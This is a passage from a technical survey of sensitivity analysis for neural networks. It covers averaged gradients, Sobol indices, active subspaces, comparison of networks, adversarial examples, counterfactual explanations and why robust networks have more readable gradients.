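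They tested six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, with ten participants. The early layers matched human perception better than the deeper ones. In deeper layers, the distortions predicted to be most noticeable became easier to see, but in general so did those predicted to be least noticeable. The deeper layers were therefore insensitive to some changes that people see easily.

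A second experiment, with 19 participants, compared models fitted to people's ratings of distorted images. On ratings not used for fitting, a standard network with 436,908 parameters achieved a correlation of 0.86, and a 12-parameter model based on the early visual system achieved 0.82. But the small model's eigen-distortions predicted what people could see much better than the large network's did. The ratings covered a fixed set of distortions, and the eigen-distortions exposed errors that did not show up in that set.

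The test covers only two directions for each of six images, and it depends on the assumption about noise. It also tests models as theories of human vision, so a direction may accurately describe what a network responds to most even if people can hardly see the change.

Feather and colleagues point out another limitation: two models can share their most extreme directions and still differ in between. They instead search for a pair of distortions for which the relative sensitivities of several models differ as much as possible. For four versions of the small early-vision model, the optimised pair separated the versions, whereas random distortions barely did. When they adjusted the pair so that one of the simplified versions was equally sensitive to both distortions, one distortion was obvious to the eye and the other was invisible. This comparison with human vision relied on looking at the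 images, not on measured thresholds.

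## One input or many: averaging sensitivity over data

A direction of greatest change describes a network at one input. Deciding which measurements to stop collecting, or finding which parts of molecules generally lead a model to predict danger, requires knowing how the model behaves across many inputs. The usual approach is to compute derivatives at many data points and average them, but different ways of averaging can identify different features as important.

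### Pruning the inputs of a network

In the early 1990s, researchers used derivatives to make networks smaller. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describes networks that modelled the production of gallium arsenide chips. One of them predicted five electrical properties from six earlier measurements, using 12 hidden neurons. Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete wanted to find inputs that such networks could do without. They wrote the Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer as

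$$S=O'\,W\,Y'\,V .$$

Here $V$ and $W$ contain the weights into and out of the hidden layer, and the diagonal matrices $Y'$ and $O'$ contain the slopes of the hidden and output neurons' activation functions. Training fixes the weights, but the slopes depend on the input values, so every training example gives a different $S$. An input with no effect in one example may have a large effect in another. Zurada and his co-authors therefore needed a measure over the whole training set before they could delete an input. Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995) returned to the subject in *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis*.

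Baehrens and colleagues later objected that input pruning takes only an "ensemble view", but they also had to average over data to learn something about their own model as a whole.

### Two averages, two answers

Suppose half the inputs have the gradient $(5,1)$ and the other half have $(-5,1)$. The function $5|x_1|+x_2$ has these gradients if the data are split equally between the two sides of $x_1=0$. The mean gradient is $(0,1)$, which points entirely along feature 2.

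The alternative is to multiply each gradient by its own transpose before averaging. This gives the mean outer product:

$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top\big]=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}25&5\\5&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}25&-5\\-5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}25&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its top eigenvector is $(1,0)$, which points entirely along feature 1.

Both answers are correct. If we apply the same small step $v$ to every input, the average change in the output is proportional to $\langle\mathbb{E}[\nabla f],v\rangle$, and the average squared change is proportional to $v^\top Cv$. Raising feature 2 on every input increases the average output fastest. Raising feature 1 changes individual outputs far more, but half rise and half fall, so the average stays the same.

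The two averages are related by

$$C=\bar g\,\bar g^\top+\mathrm{Cov}(\nabla f),$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean gradient. If the gradients hardly vary, the covariance is small and both averages give nearly the same direction. A simple check is to divide the squared length of the mean gradient by the mean squared length of the gradients. In the example this is $1/26$, or about 4%, so nearly all of the sensitivity has cancelled.

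The mean outer product $C$ loses the overall sign, because $v$ and $-v$ give the same value of $v^\top Cv$, but it can still show how features work together. For the gradients $(5,1)$ and $(-5,-1)$, the mean gradient is zero, but the top eigenvector of $C$ is $(0.98,0.20)$. Its entries have the same sign, which shows that increasing either feature always changes the output in the same direction as increasing the other, but not whether the output rises or falls.

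For several outputs, the matrix to average is $J^\top J$. The top eigenvector of $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking all the Jacobians vertically. The Jacobian lens for language models instead averages the Jacobians themselves, which keeps their signs, so positive and negative entries can cancel.

### Slopes or variance

Engineers have long faced the same choice in *global* sensitivity analysis, which measures how a model responds over a range of inputs. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) traces the derivative-based approach back to a screening method by Morris. That method picks random starting points, changes one input at a time by a fairly large step, and divides the change in output by the step. The mean of these ratios indicates an input's overall influence, and a large standard deviation indicates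 that its effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs. Because positive and negative ratios can cancel, a later version averages their absolute values.

Derivative-based measures replace the large steps with exact derivatives. The most useful one in practice, according to Kucherenko and Iooss, is the mean squared derivative:

$$\nu_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

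These values are the diagonal entries of $C$, as Constantine and Diaz (2015) point out in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*.

*Sobol indices* measure variance instead of slopes. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) defines the first-order and total indices, which for a single input are

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}=1-S_{\sim i},$$

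where $\sim i$ stands for all inputs except $i$. The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that comes from input $i$ alone. The total index adds the share from its interactions. For the product $x_1x_2$, with both inputs spread evenly and independently between $-1$ and $1$, fixing one input leaves an average output of zero whatever its value. Both first-order indices are therefore 0. Both total indices are 1, because all the variance comes from the interaction.

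For $5|x_1|+x_2$ over the same range, the measures give:

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean derivative | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 5 | 1 |
| Mean squared derivative | 25 | 1 |
| Sobol index (first-order and total) | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Ranking inputs by slope can also give a different order from ranking them by their contribution to the variance. In $x_1+0.05\sin(40\pi x_2)$, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second input adds a tiny, steep ripple. The mean squared derivative is 19.7 for the second input and 1 for the first, but the second input accounts for only 1.5% of the variance. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can be very different for highly nonlinear models.

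There is a guarantee in one direction. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}\le\frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

An input with a small enough mean squared derivative is therefore safe to ignore, but one with a large value may or may not matter. For the ripple, the bound is about 24, which is uninformative because the index cannot exceed 1.

The main argument for derivatives is that they take less computation than total Sobol indices. Constantine and Diaz estimate total Sobol indices with a standard sampling formula that needs $M(m+1)$ evaluations for $m$ inputs and a sample size of $M$. For an image with 256 pixels and a sample size of 1,000, that is 257,000 evaluations. One backward pass for each of 1,000 images gives the mean squared derivatives for all 256 pixels, and by Kucherenko and Iooss's figures, each pass takes at most about as much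 computation as six evaluations.

Derivatives are also more vulnerable to noise, because even small noise can have steep slopes. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) introduces a measure that was more robust than two derivative-based measures when the function was noisy.

Sobol indices are also hard to apply to trained networks because the variance decomposition behind them assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Varying pixels separately would mostly produce images unlike any in the data. Averaging derivatives over real images keeps the starting points realistic, though the directions of change may not be.

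### Important directions instead of important inputs

Ranking inputs one by one can miss a simple structure that involves several of them. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, use the example

$$f(x_1,x_2)=e^{0.7x_1+0.3x_2}$$

with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$. On their own, the inputs contribute variances of 0.1915 and 0.0361, out of a total of 0.233. The ranking correctly puts $x_1$ first, but it suggests that the function needs two inputs. In fact the output depends only on the combination $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$, and it doesn't change at all along the direction $(0.3,-0.7)$.

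The eigenvectors of $C$ reveal this. Constantine and colleagues prove that each eigenvalue equals the mean squared slope along its eigenvector:

$$\lambda_i=w_i^\top Cw_i=\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla f^\top w_i)^2\big].$$

If the first few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the function varies mainly along the corresponding eigenvectors, which span the *active subspace*. If an eigenvalue is zero, the output is constant along its eigenvector everywhere in the range. In the example, $C$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and a single gradient is enough to find its eigenvector.

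In general, one samples many inputs, computes the gradient at each and averages the outer products of the gradients with themselves. Sampling works poorly if the function changes only in a small part of the input range, because few or no samples will fall there.

Constantine and Diaz tested the approach on a formula for the time a piston takes to complete one cycle, which has seven inputs. The total Sobol indices were 0.60 for the piston's surface area and 0.35 for the initial gas volume, and their entries in the first eigenvector were $-0.79$ and $0.58$. The opposite signs show that the two inputs change the cycle time in opposite directions, which the Sobol indices cannot show. The measures they compared ranked the inputs consistently, but they stress that this may not happen for other functions.

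The caution about nearly equal singular values applies to these eigenvalues too. For $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$, $C$ has two eigenvalues of $1/3$. Keeping only one eigenvector could make $x_2$ appear to have no influence, even though the function depends equally on both inputs.

### Toxic substructures and the exception of steroids

Baehrens and colleagues used a mean gradient to find out what a classifier had learned about which chemicals cause mutations. Their data were results from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test for mutagenicity, for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, rescaled using each count's mean and variance in the training set. Their classifier was a Gaussian process, a differentiable probabilistic model. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and computed an explanation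 vector for each of the other 4,512. The classifier's area under the curve was 84%, which means a randomly chosen mutagenic compound had an 84% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one.

They then ranked the 142 features by their mean gradient. Chemists already knew that ten of the features were toxic substructures and five were detoxifying ones. Nine of the ten toxic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds in the data contained it. The five detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had in the last five places. A random ordering would give either group a mean rank of about 71.5 on average. Ten other random splits of the data confirmed the results.

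The ranking is good evidence that the classifier's slopes reflected real chemistry, since the classifier was not given a list of toxic substructures. But the ranking covers all compounds together, which hides an important exception. Epoxides, one of the toxic substructures, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroids that contained them, but gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, and the classifier had learned this from the data. A second toxic substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have less effect in steroids, though the pattern was less clear.

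Such a group has little effect on an average. In an invented example where 5% of compounds are steroids with a slope of $-0.01$ and the rest have a slope of $0.20$, the mean slope is 0.19 and the square root of the mean squared slope is 0.195. Neither average shows that steroids are an exception, so a chemist working on a steroid drug would wrongly conclude that removing an epoxide would lower the predicted risk.

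Baehrens and colleagues found the exception by plotting the gradients of steroids and other compounds separately. That requires knowing which group to look at. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, propose a more systematic search. They divide the input range into small regions, compute the active subspace in each and measure its distance from the global one:

$$\big\|W_1W_1^\top-\widetilde W_1\widetilde W_1^\top\big\| ,$$

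where the columns of $W_1$ and $\widetilde W_1$ are the leading global and local eigenvectors. If each subspace has one dimension, the distance is the sine of the angle between them. They applied this to the function $e^{0.7x_1^2x_2+0.3x_2}$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Overall, $x_2$ was slightly more influential than $x_1$, but in 2,187 of 10,000 regions the order was reversed.

A full grid is impossible for 142 features, since splitting each feature's range in two would give more than $10^{42}$ regions. In practice, one has to divide the data by known categories or clusters of similar inputs, and an exception spread across several groups can still go unnoticed.

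### A stable axis that most events do not share

An average can also be reproducible without being typical. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a network trained on simulated data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from neutrinos. The network summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small output network, the *direction head*, uses them to predict where the neutrino came from.

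To find out what the direction head responds to, the researchers computed its Jacobian with respect to the 256 numbers for each of 8,000 events and averaged $J^\top J$. They repeated the calculation on a separate set of events. The leading eigenvectors of the two averages differed by only 5.6 degrees, whereas two random axes in a space of this size are usually close to 90 degrees apart. The leading eigenvector from the first set accounted for 98% of the total squared sensitivity in the second. It didn't closely match any physical property the researchers had identified in the representation, such as the brightness of an event.

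The median share of an event's own sensitivity that lay along this axis was 0%, and the mean was 14.9%. For most events, the direction head hardly responded to small changes in any direction, and a minority of very sensitive events determined the average.

Suppose, for example, that one event in a hundred has a squared sensitivity of 1,000 along some axis, and each of the others has 0.1 along axes perpendicular to it. The first axis then accounts for 99% of the total squared sensitivity but none of the sensitivity of the other events. A second sample with the same proportion of sensitive events would give the same axis. Checking the result on new data can therefore show that the axis is not an accident of sampling, but not that it describes most events.

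One remedy is to divide each event's $J^\top J$ by the sum of its diagonal entries before averaging, so that every event has equal weight. The share of a fixed axis is then its mean share per event, which was 14.9% here instead of 98%. The drawback is that events to which the head hardly responds count as much as all the others.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second output network on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction head's error, and its leading axis is an example of a typical one. It accounted for 78% of the total squared sensitivity and a median of 77% of each event's own. Any report of an averaged direction should give both the share of the total and the median share per event, because the first alone would have made the direction head's axis look more important than this one.

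### Comparing networks by what they respond to

Averaged sensitivities also make it possible to compare networks with different internal structures. The neurons of two networks do not correspond to each other, but both networks receive the same inputs, so their matrices $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$ refer to the same input directions. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, use this to measure how similar two networks are. They choose $k$ directions in which the input may change, compute the average matrices $A$ and $B$ for these directions, and define the similarity as

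$$\exp\left(-\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k(\ln\gamma_j)^2}\right),$$

where the $\gamma_j$ are the eigenvalues of $A^{-1}B$. They first add a small constant to the diagonals so that the inverse exists.

Identical matrices have a similarity of 1. If one network has the average matrix $\mathrm{diag}(25,1)$ and another has $\mathrm{diag}(1,25)$, the eigenvalues are $1/25$ and 25, and the similarity is 0.04. Doubling all of a network's slopes multiplies its matrix by four, so its similarity to the original is 0.25. To compare only the relative sensitivity to different directions, one can first divide each matrix by the sum of its diagonal entries.

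The usual methods compare activations instead. One of the most common, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), measures whether two networks place the same inputs in similar positions relative to each other. In a basic test, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried to match the eight layers of separately trained small image classifiers. Their measure found the right layer in 93.8% of cases at best and CKA in 94.4%, so sensitivities offer no advantage for matching layers. With random input directions, their measure found the right layer in only 85.1% of cases.

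Averaged sensitivity matrices are more useful for finding out how networks differ. The researchers compared image classifiers with the same architecture, some trained normally and others trained to resist adversarial perturbations. For each class of image, they subtracted one group's average matrix from the other's. The eigenvectors of this difference that have the most extreme eigenvalues are the changes to which one group is much more sensitive than the other. When the researchers applied these changes to new images, the responses of new networks from the two groups differed more than they did for three kinds of control changes. The method found little difference between two of the training methods for resisting perturbations, so it does not find a large difference between every pair of groups.

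The same approach works for brains, with derivatives estimated from recordings. The recordings came from mice viewing striped patterns that varied in orientation, stripe width and position. The task was to identify which area of the visual cortex a recording came from by matching it to recordings from other mice. Sensitivities weighted by the neurons' noise identified the right area in 45.8% of cases, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% for guessing. Without the noise weighting, they were right in only 22.2%. In a harder task, identifying the depth of a recording within one area, CKA did slightly better, with 48.3% against 46.6%.

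The choice of input directions mattered here too. Leaving out orientation and using only stripe width and position raised the accuracy for areas from 45.8% to 50.0%. Two networks or brain areas can therefore have similar sensitivity to one set of changes and different sensitivity to another, so a similarity score means little unless the reader knows which changes were used.

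## Directions in raw input space and adversarial examples

The obvious place to look for an image classifier's direction of greatest output change is the space of pixel values. In early experiments on small images of digits, this direction often looked like a sensible edit to the image. In deep networks it usually looks like faint noise, yet a barely visible step along it can change the predicted class.

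### Turning a two into an eight

Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 100 images of 16 by 16 pixels to separate handwritten twos from eights. This kind of classifier scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, using a function called a kernel. The trained classifier misclassified 5% of the test images. To get slopes, the researchers differentiated a smooth imitation of the classifier, as they had for the irises. The imitation disagreed with the original on 2% of the test images.

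Drawing the image after each of several equal steps along the direction made the direction visible. For many twos, the steps added the strokes needed to make an eight, and sometimes removed dark spots that only a two has. One "two" was really a dash included in the data by mistake, but the vector still showed what to add and remove. Some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cloud of eights. The vectors were less pronounced on test images.

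The imitation's formula explains why these vectors are readable. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the other class and $\sigma$ is the width of its smoothing, the derivative simplifies to

$$\nabla p=\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2}\,\big(m_{\text{other}}-m_{\text{own}}\big),$$

where each $m$ is an average of the training images that the classifier assigns to that class, with nearby images weighted more heavily. For a two, the explanation is an average eight minus an average two, so it was bound to consist of strokes. It shows what distinguishes the two classes near that digit. But, as Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge, two classifiers that agree on every label get exactly the same explanation from this procedure, even if their own slopes differ.

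### Imperceptible changes in deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues worked with the slopes of the networks themselves. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r\|r\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

They solved this approximately with a gradient-based search and named the results *adversarial examples*. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

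This search is closely related to finding the direction of greatest change. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021) point out in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that if the original and altered images lie on the same linear piece of the network, the shortest change that alters the decision is parallel to the gradient.

The direction of a change to the input matters far more than its size. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

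Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks lack the local smoothness that many kernel methods assume. Adversarial examples can also fool kernel classifiers, however. Goodfellow and colleagues applied their sign-of-gradient attack to test digits, changing every pixel by 0.25. A shallow kernel-based network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%. A deeper network of another type misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

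The problem also occurs without a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens. The same kind of step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A linear model's weights show exactly what it responds to, yet the pattern of signs that caused these errors was not recognisable as having anything to do with threes and sevens.

### Many small slopes

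Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the number of inputs. If each of $n$ inputs may change by at most $\epsilon$, and the mean absolute slope is $m$, the sign-of-gradient step raises a linear output by $\epsilon mn$.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by one brightness level, $1/255$, and the mean absolute slope of a logit is 0.01, the logit rises by

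$$\frac{150{,}528\times0.01}{255}\approx5.9 .$$

If the other logits stay the same, increasing a class's logit by about 5.9 raises its probability from 1% to 79%. A single pixel value contributes only about 0.00004 to the logit increase, so no small region can be identified as the cause.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects on the logit mostly cancel. With slopes of equal size, the logit typically changes by $\epsilon m\sqrt n$, or about 0.015. Both steps have the same Euclidean length and would be equally hard to see, but the aligned step changes the logit 388 times as much.

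The argument explains why invisible changes can be effective, why random noise of the same size is harmless and why linear classifiers are vulnerable too. It also helps to explain why a perturbation made for one network can fool another, since classifiers trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. Szegedy and colleagues trained digit networks on separate halves of the data. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other in only 5.9% of cases, but in 43% when enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1. Random noise of that size caused errors in 2.7% of cases.

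Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the logits of a digit network changed almost linearly along the adversarial direction, and that the network kept predicting the wrong class over a wide range of step sizes. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' earlier suggestion that adversarial examples are rare points scattered densely through the input space.

The argument does not explain why the slopes are as large as they are. If an image has four times as many pixels and the slopes are a quarter as large, $\epsilon mn$ stays the same, so a large number of inputs does not by itself guarantee a large change in the output. Whether a rise of 5.9 changes the decision also depends on the initial gap between the logits.

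Tanay and Griffin disputed the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), they showed that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples to occur, and argued that these examples lie slightly outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary.

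Suppose a classifier has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_2$ is zero in all real data and the sign of $x_1$ determines the class. The scores $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ then classify every real input identically. The point $(1,0)$ is a distance of 1 from the first score's boundary, but only about 0.1 from the second's, which is tilted. The direction of greatest change for the second score is $(0.10,0.995)$, which lies almost entirely along $x_2$, the input that never varies in real data. This direction is *off-manifold*, meaning that it leads away from the region where real data lie.

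### Noise or predictive patterns

This adversarial direction reflects a slope that plays no part in classifying real images, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many others are patterns that do predict the class.

They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input that produces a number. With labels $y$ of $1$ or $-1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

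$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A *non-robust* feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both robust and non-robust features, because it does not account for perturbations.

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, the researchers altered each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to some other class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, a picture of a dog might now simply have the wrong label, "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered ones with correct labels:

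| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most informative because all dogs in that dataset might be labeled "cat", so anything a network learned from the visible shape would lead to wrong answers in the test. The correct answers must come mainly from the small perturbations.

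A second experiment used training images rebuilt to contain mainly the features used by a network that resists perturbations. Ordinary training on these images produced an accurate and fairly robust classifier. Vulnerability to adversarial examples therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

The experiments do not show that every adversarial perturbation is a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues report that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify real images. They also cite Goh, who found that robust features leaking into the perturbations could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. The experiments are also limited as a guide to explaining a single decision, because the new networks learned from perturbations pooled over a whole training set. A pattern can be predictive across thousands of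 images even when most of any one perturbation is noise.

Some predictive patterns may be partly recognisable to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with robust, recognisable ones, while others are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to adversarial images. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images. This suggests some overlap with human perception, though choosing from a list of labels is much easier than interpreting an explanation unaided.

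How this dispute is resolved determines what a cleaned-up explanation leaves out. Removing the noisy part of a direction gives a better picture of how the network classifies real images if that part is like the $10x_2$ term, but hides part of what makes the network accurate if it is a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on such patterns. On either view, the raw direction is still the one that changes the output most.

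### Adversarial and counterfactual examples

People who study automated decisions use nearly the same calculation to explain them. A *counterfactual explanation* presents an input close to the original that would have led to a different decision. Freiesleben writes the search for both kinds of example as

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;d(x,x')+\lambda\,d'\big(f(x'),y_{\text{des}}\big),$$

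where $d$ is the distance from the original input, $d'$ is the distance between the output and the desired one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The idea of a close alternative comes from philosophy. In David Lewis's account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which S holds. Lewis admitted that similarity between worlds was the weak point of the theory. In the formula, the distance $d$ measures similarity, and Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of whether two images show similar things.

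Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared specific methods from the two fields. Suppose the score is locally linear with gradient $w$, and it must rise by $m$ to reach its target. A common counterfactual method minimises the squared distance from the target plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the step. Its solution is

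$$\delta=m\,(ww^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}w=\frac{m}{\lambda+\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

The step is parallel to the gradient for every value of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it becomes $\delta=mw/\|w\|^2$, the same step that an attack called DeepFool takes to reach the decision boundary. With $w=(3,4)$ and a required rise of 5, both methods give $(0.6,0.8)$. An explanation method and an attack can therefore produce the same step on a locally linear model. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for two methods that use a decoder to keep the changes realistic, provided both use the same decoder and are allowed to change every feature.

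Freiesleben finds two differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples that the shared formula leaves out. An adversarial example must be misclassified, so identifying one depends on the true label, whereas a counterfactual's new class may be correct. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an attacker can accept a larger change as long as it deceives.

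In Freiesleben's example, a bank's system rejects a loan application. One explanation is that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. Someone who wants to cheat might discover that claiming two extra pets also reverses the decision, even though the pets don't make the applicant any more creditworthy.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) describe the two procedures as formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to how much the inputs mean to people, since a salary already means something to the applicant but one pixel's brightness means very little to anyone. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require interpreting the hidden layers.

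The gradient in pixel space cannot establish whether a change is an explanation or an attack, so someone has to look at the altered image and decide what it shows. A person would agree that the digit two in Baehrens and colleagues' example has become an eight once it gains the missing strokes. But if the network classifies an altered photograph of a bus as an ostrich when it still looks like a bus, the change has exposed an error in the network.

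### Why robust networks have more readable gradients

*Adversarial training* replaces each training example with a perturbed version that raises the loss as much as possible. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size only reduced it to 86.2%. The trained network's weights also became more localised and easier to interpret.

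Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that the input gradients of robust networks agree much better with human perception. These gradients tend to show the edges and parts of the object instead of scattered noise.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two classes that have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The best classifier uses the score $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, whose gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If $\mu=(1,0.2)$ and the two inputs are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the gradient is $(1,20)$, which is 76 degrees away from the line joining the class means. The second input dominates the gradient because it varies so little within each class, even though its mean differs little between the classes.

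In their analysis, robust training leaves the mean unchanged and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller $\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, the gradient becomes $(0.84,1.46)$, which is only 49 degrees from the line between the means. An average example is now 0.67 from the boundary instead of 0.25. But accuracy falls from 98.7% to 90.8%, because the classifier makes less use of a precise, informative input. In this example, a more readable gradient comes at the price of real information.

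Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give an explanation that doesn't always involve such a loss. They split the gradient into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. For small random noise, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{mean squared change from off-manifold noise}}{\text{mean squared change from all noise}}\approx\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

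If off-manifold noise hardly changes a network's output, the network's gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. The score $x_1+10x_2$ from the earlier example is the opposite case, because the off-manifold component makes up $100/101$ of its gradient's squared length.

Penalising the size of the whole gradient can remove its off-manifold part first. In the same example, reducing the coefficient from 10 to zero lowers the penalty without changing any prediction on real data. Reducing the slope for $x_1$ also lowers the penalty, but the classifier cannot separate the classes without that slope.

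To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, each at a range of strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the strength of robust training increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity at first barely changed. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

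They measured readability by comparing each gradient with the direction that, according to an image generator, makes the image more typical of real images. The similarity was greatest at intermediate strengths of robust training, so more robust training does not always make gradients more readable. This measure is imperfect because a direction can resemble the structure of natural images without explaining a decision well.

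A direction on the data manifold can still be irrelevant to the class. For example, a realistic change to an unrelated background shouldn't affect the decision. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradients lie on a *signal manifold*, which includes only changes to the informative part of the image. In a test on digits with an added letter "A", an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. If the whole image is informative, even an ideal classifier's gradient need not pick out one object.

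This account and that of Ilyas and colleagues are compatible. A network can lose some off-manifold slopes without losing accuracy, but suppressing a precise, predictive pattern reduces accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous theory of why robust training produces the effect, and their main evidence is that the changes occur together. A robust network is also a different model from an ordinary network trained on the same images, so its readable gradient explains its own decisions and may reveal little about the ordinary network's.

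### Readable directions for ordinary networks

Three recent methods try to get readable directions from a network without retraining it.

Elliott and colleagues penalise changes in the network's internal activations because they suspected that adversarial perturbations exploit the way a small change can grow through successive layers. Szegedy and colleagues had calculated the most that each of AlexNet's layers can stretch a change. The product of those limits is about 790,000, which is only an upper bound but allows a small change to grow a great deal.

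If $M$ is the margin by which the original class leads, and $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, their method finds the image $x'$ that minimises

$$(M(x')-T)^2+\lambda'\sum_l\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\|^2+\lambda\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

The target $T$ is negative so that the class changes. For a small step, the penalties amount to a new measure of distance, $\delta^\top B\delta$, with $B=\lambda I+\lambda'\sum_lJ_l^\top J_l$, where $J_l$ is the Jacobian of layer $l$. The best direction is then proportional to $B^{-1}g$ instead of the gradient $g$.

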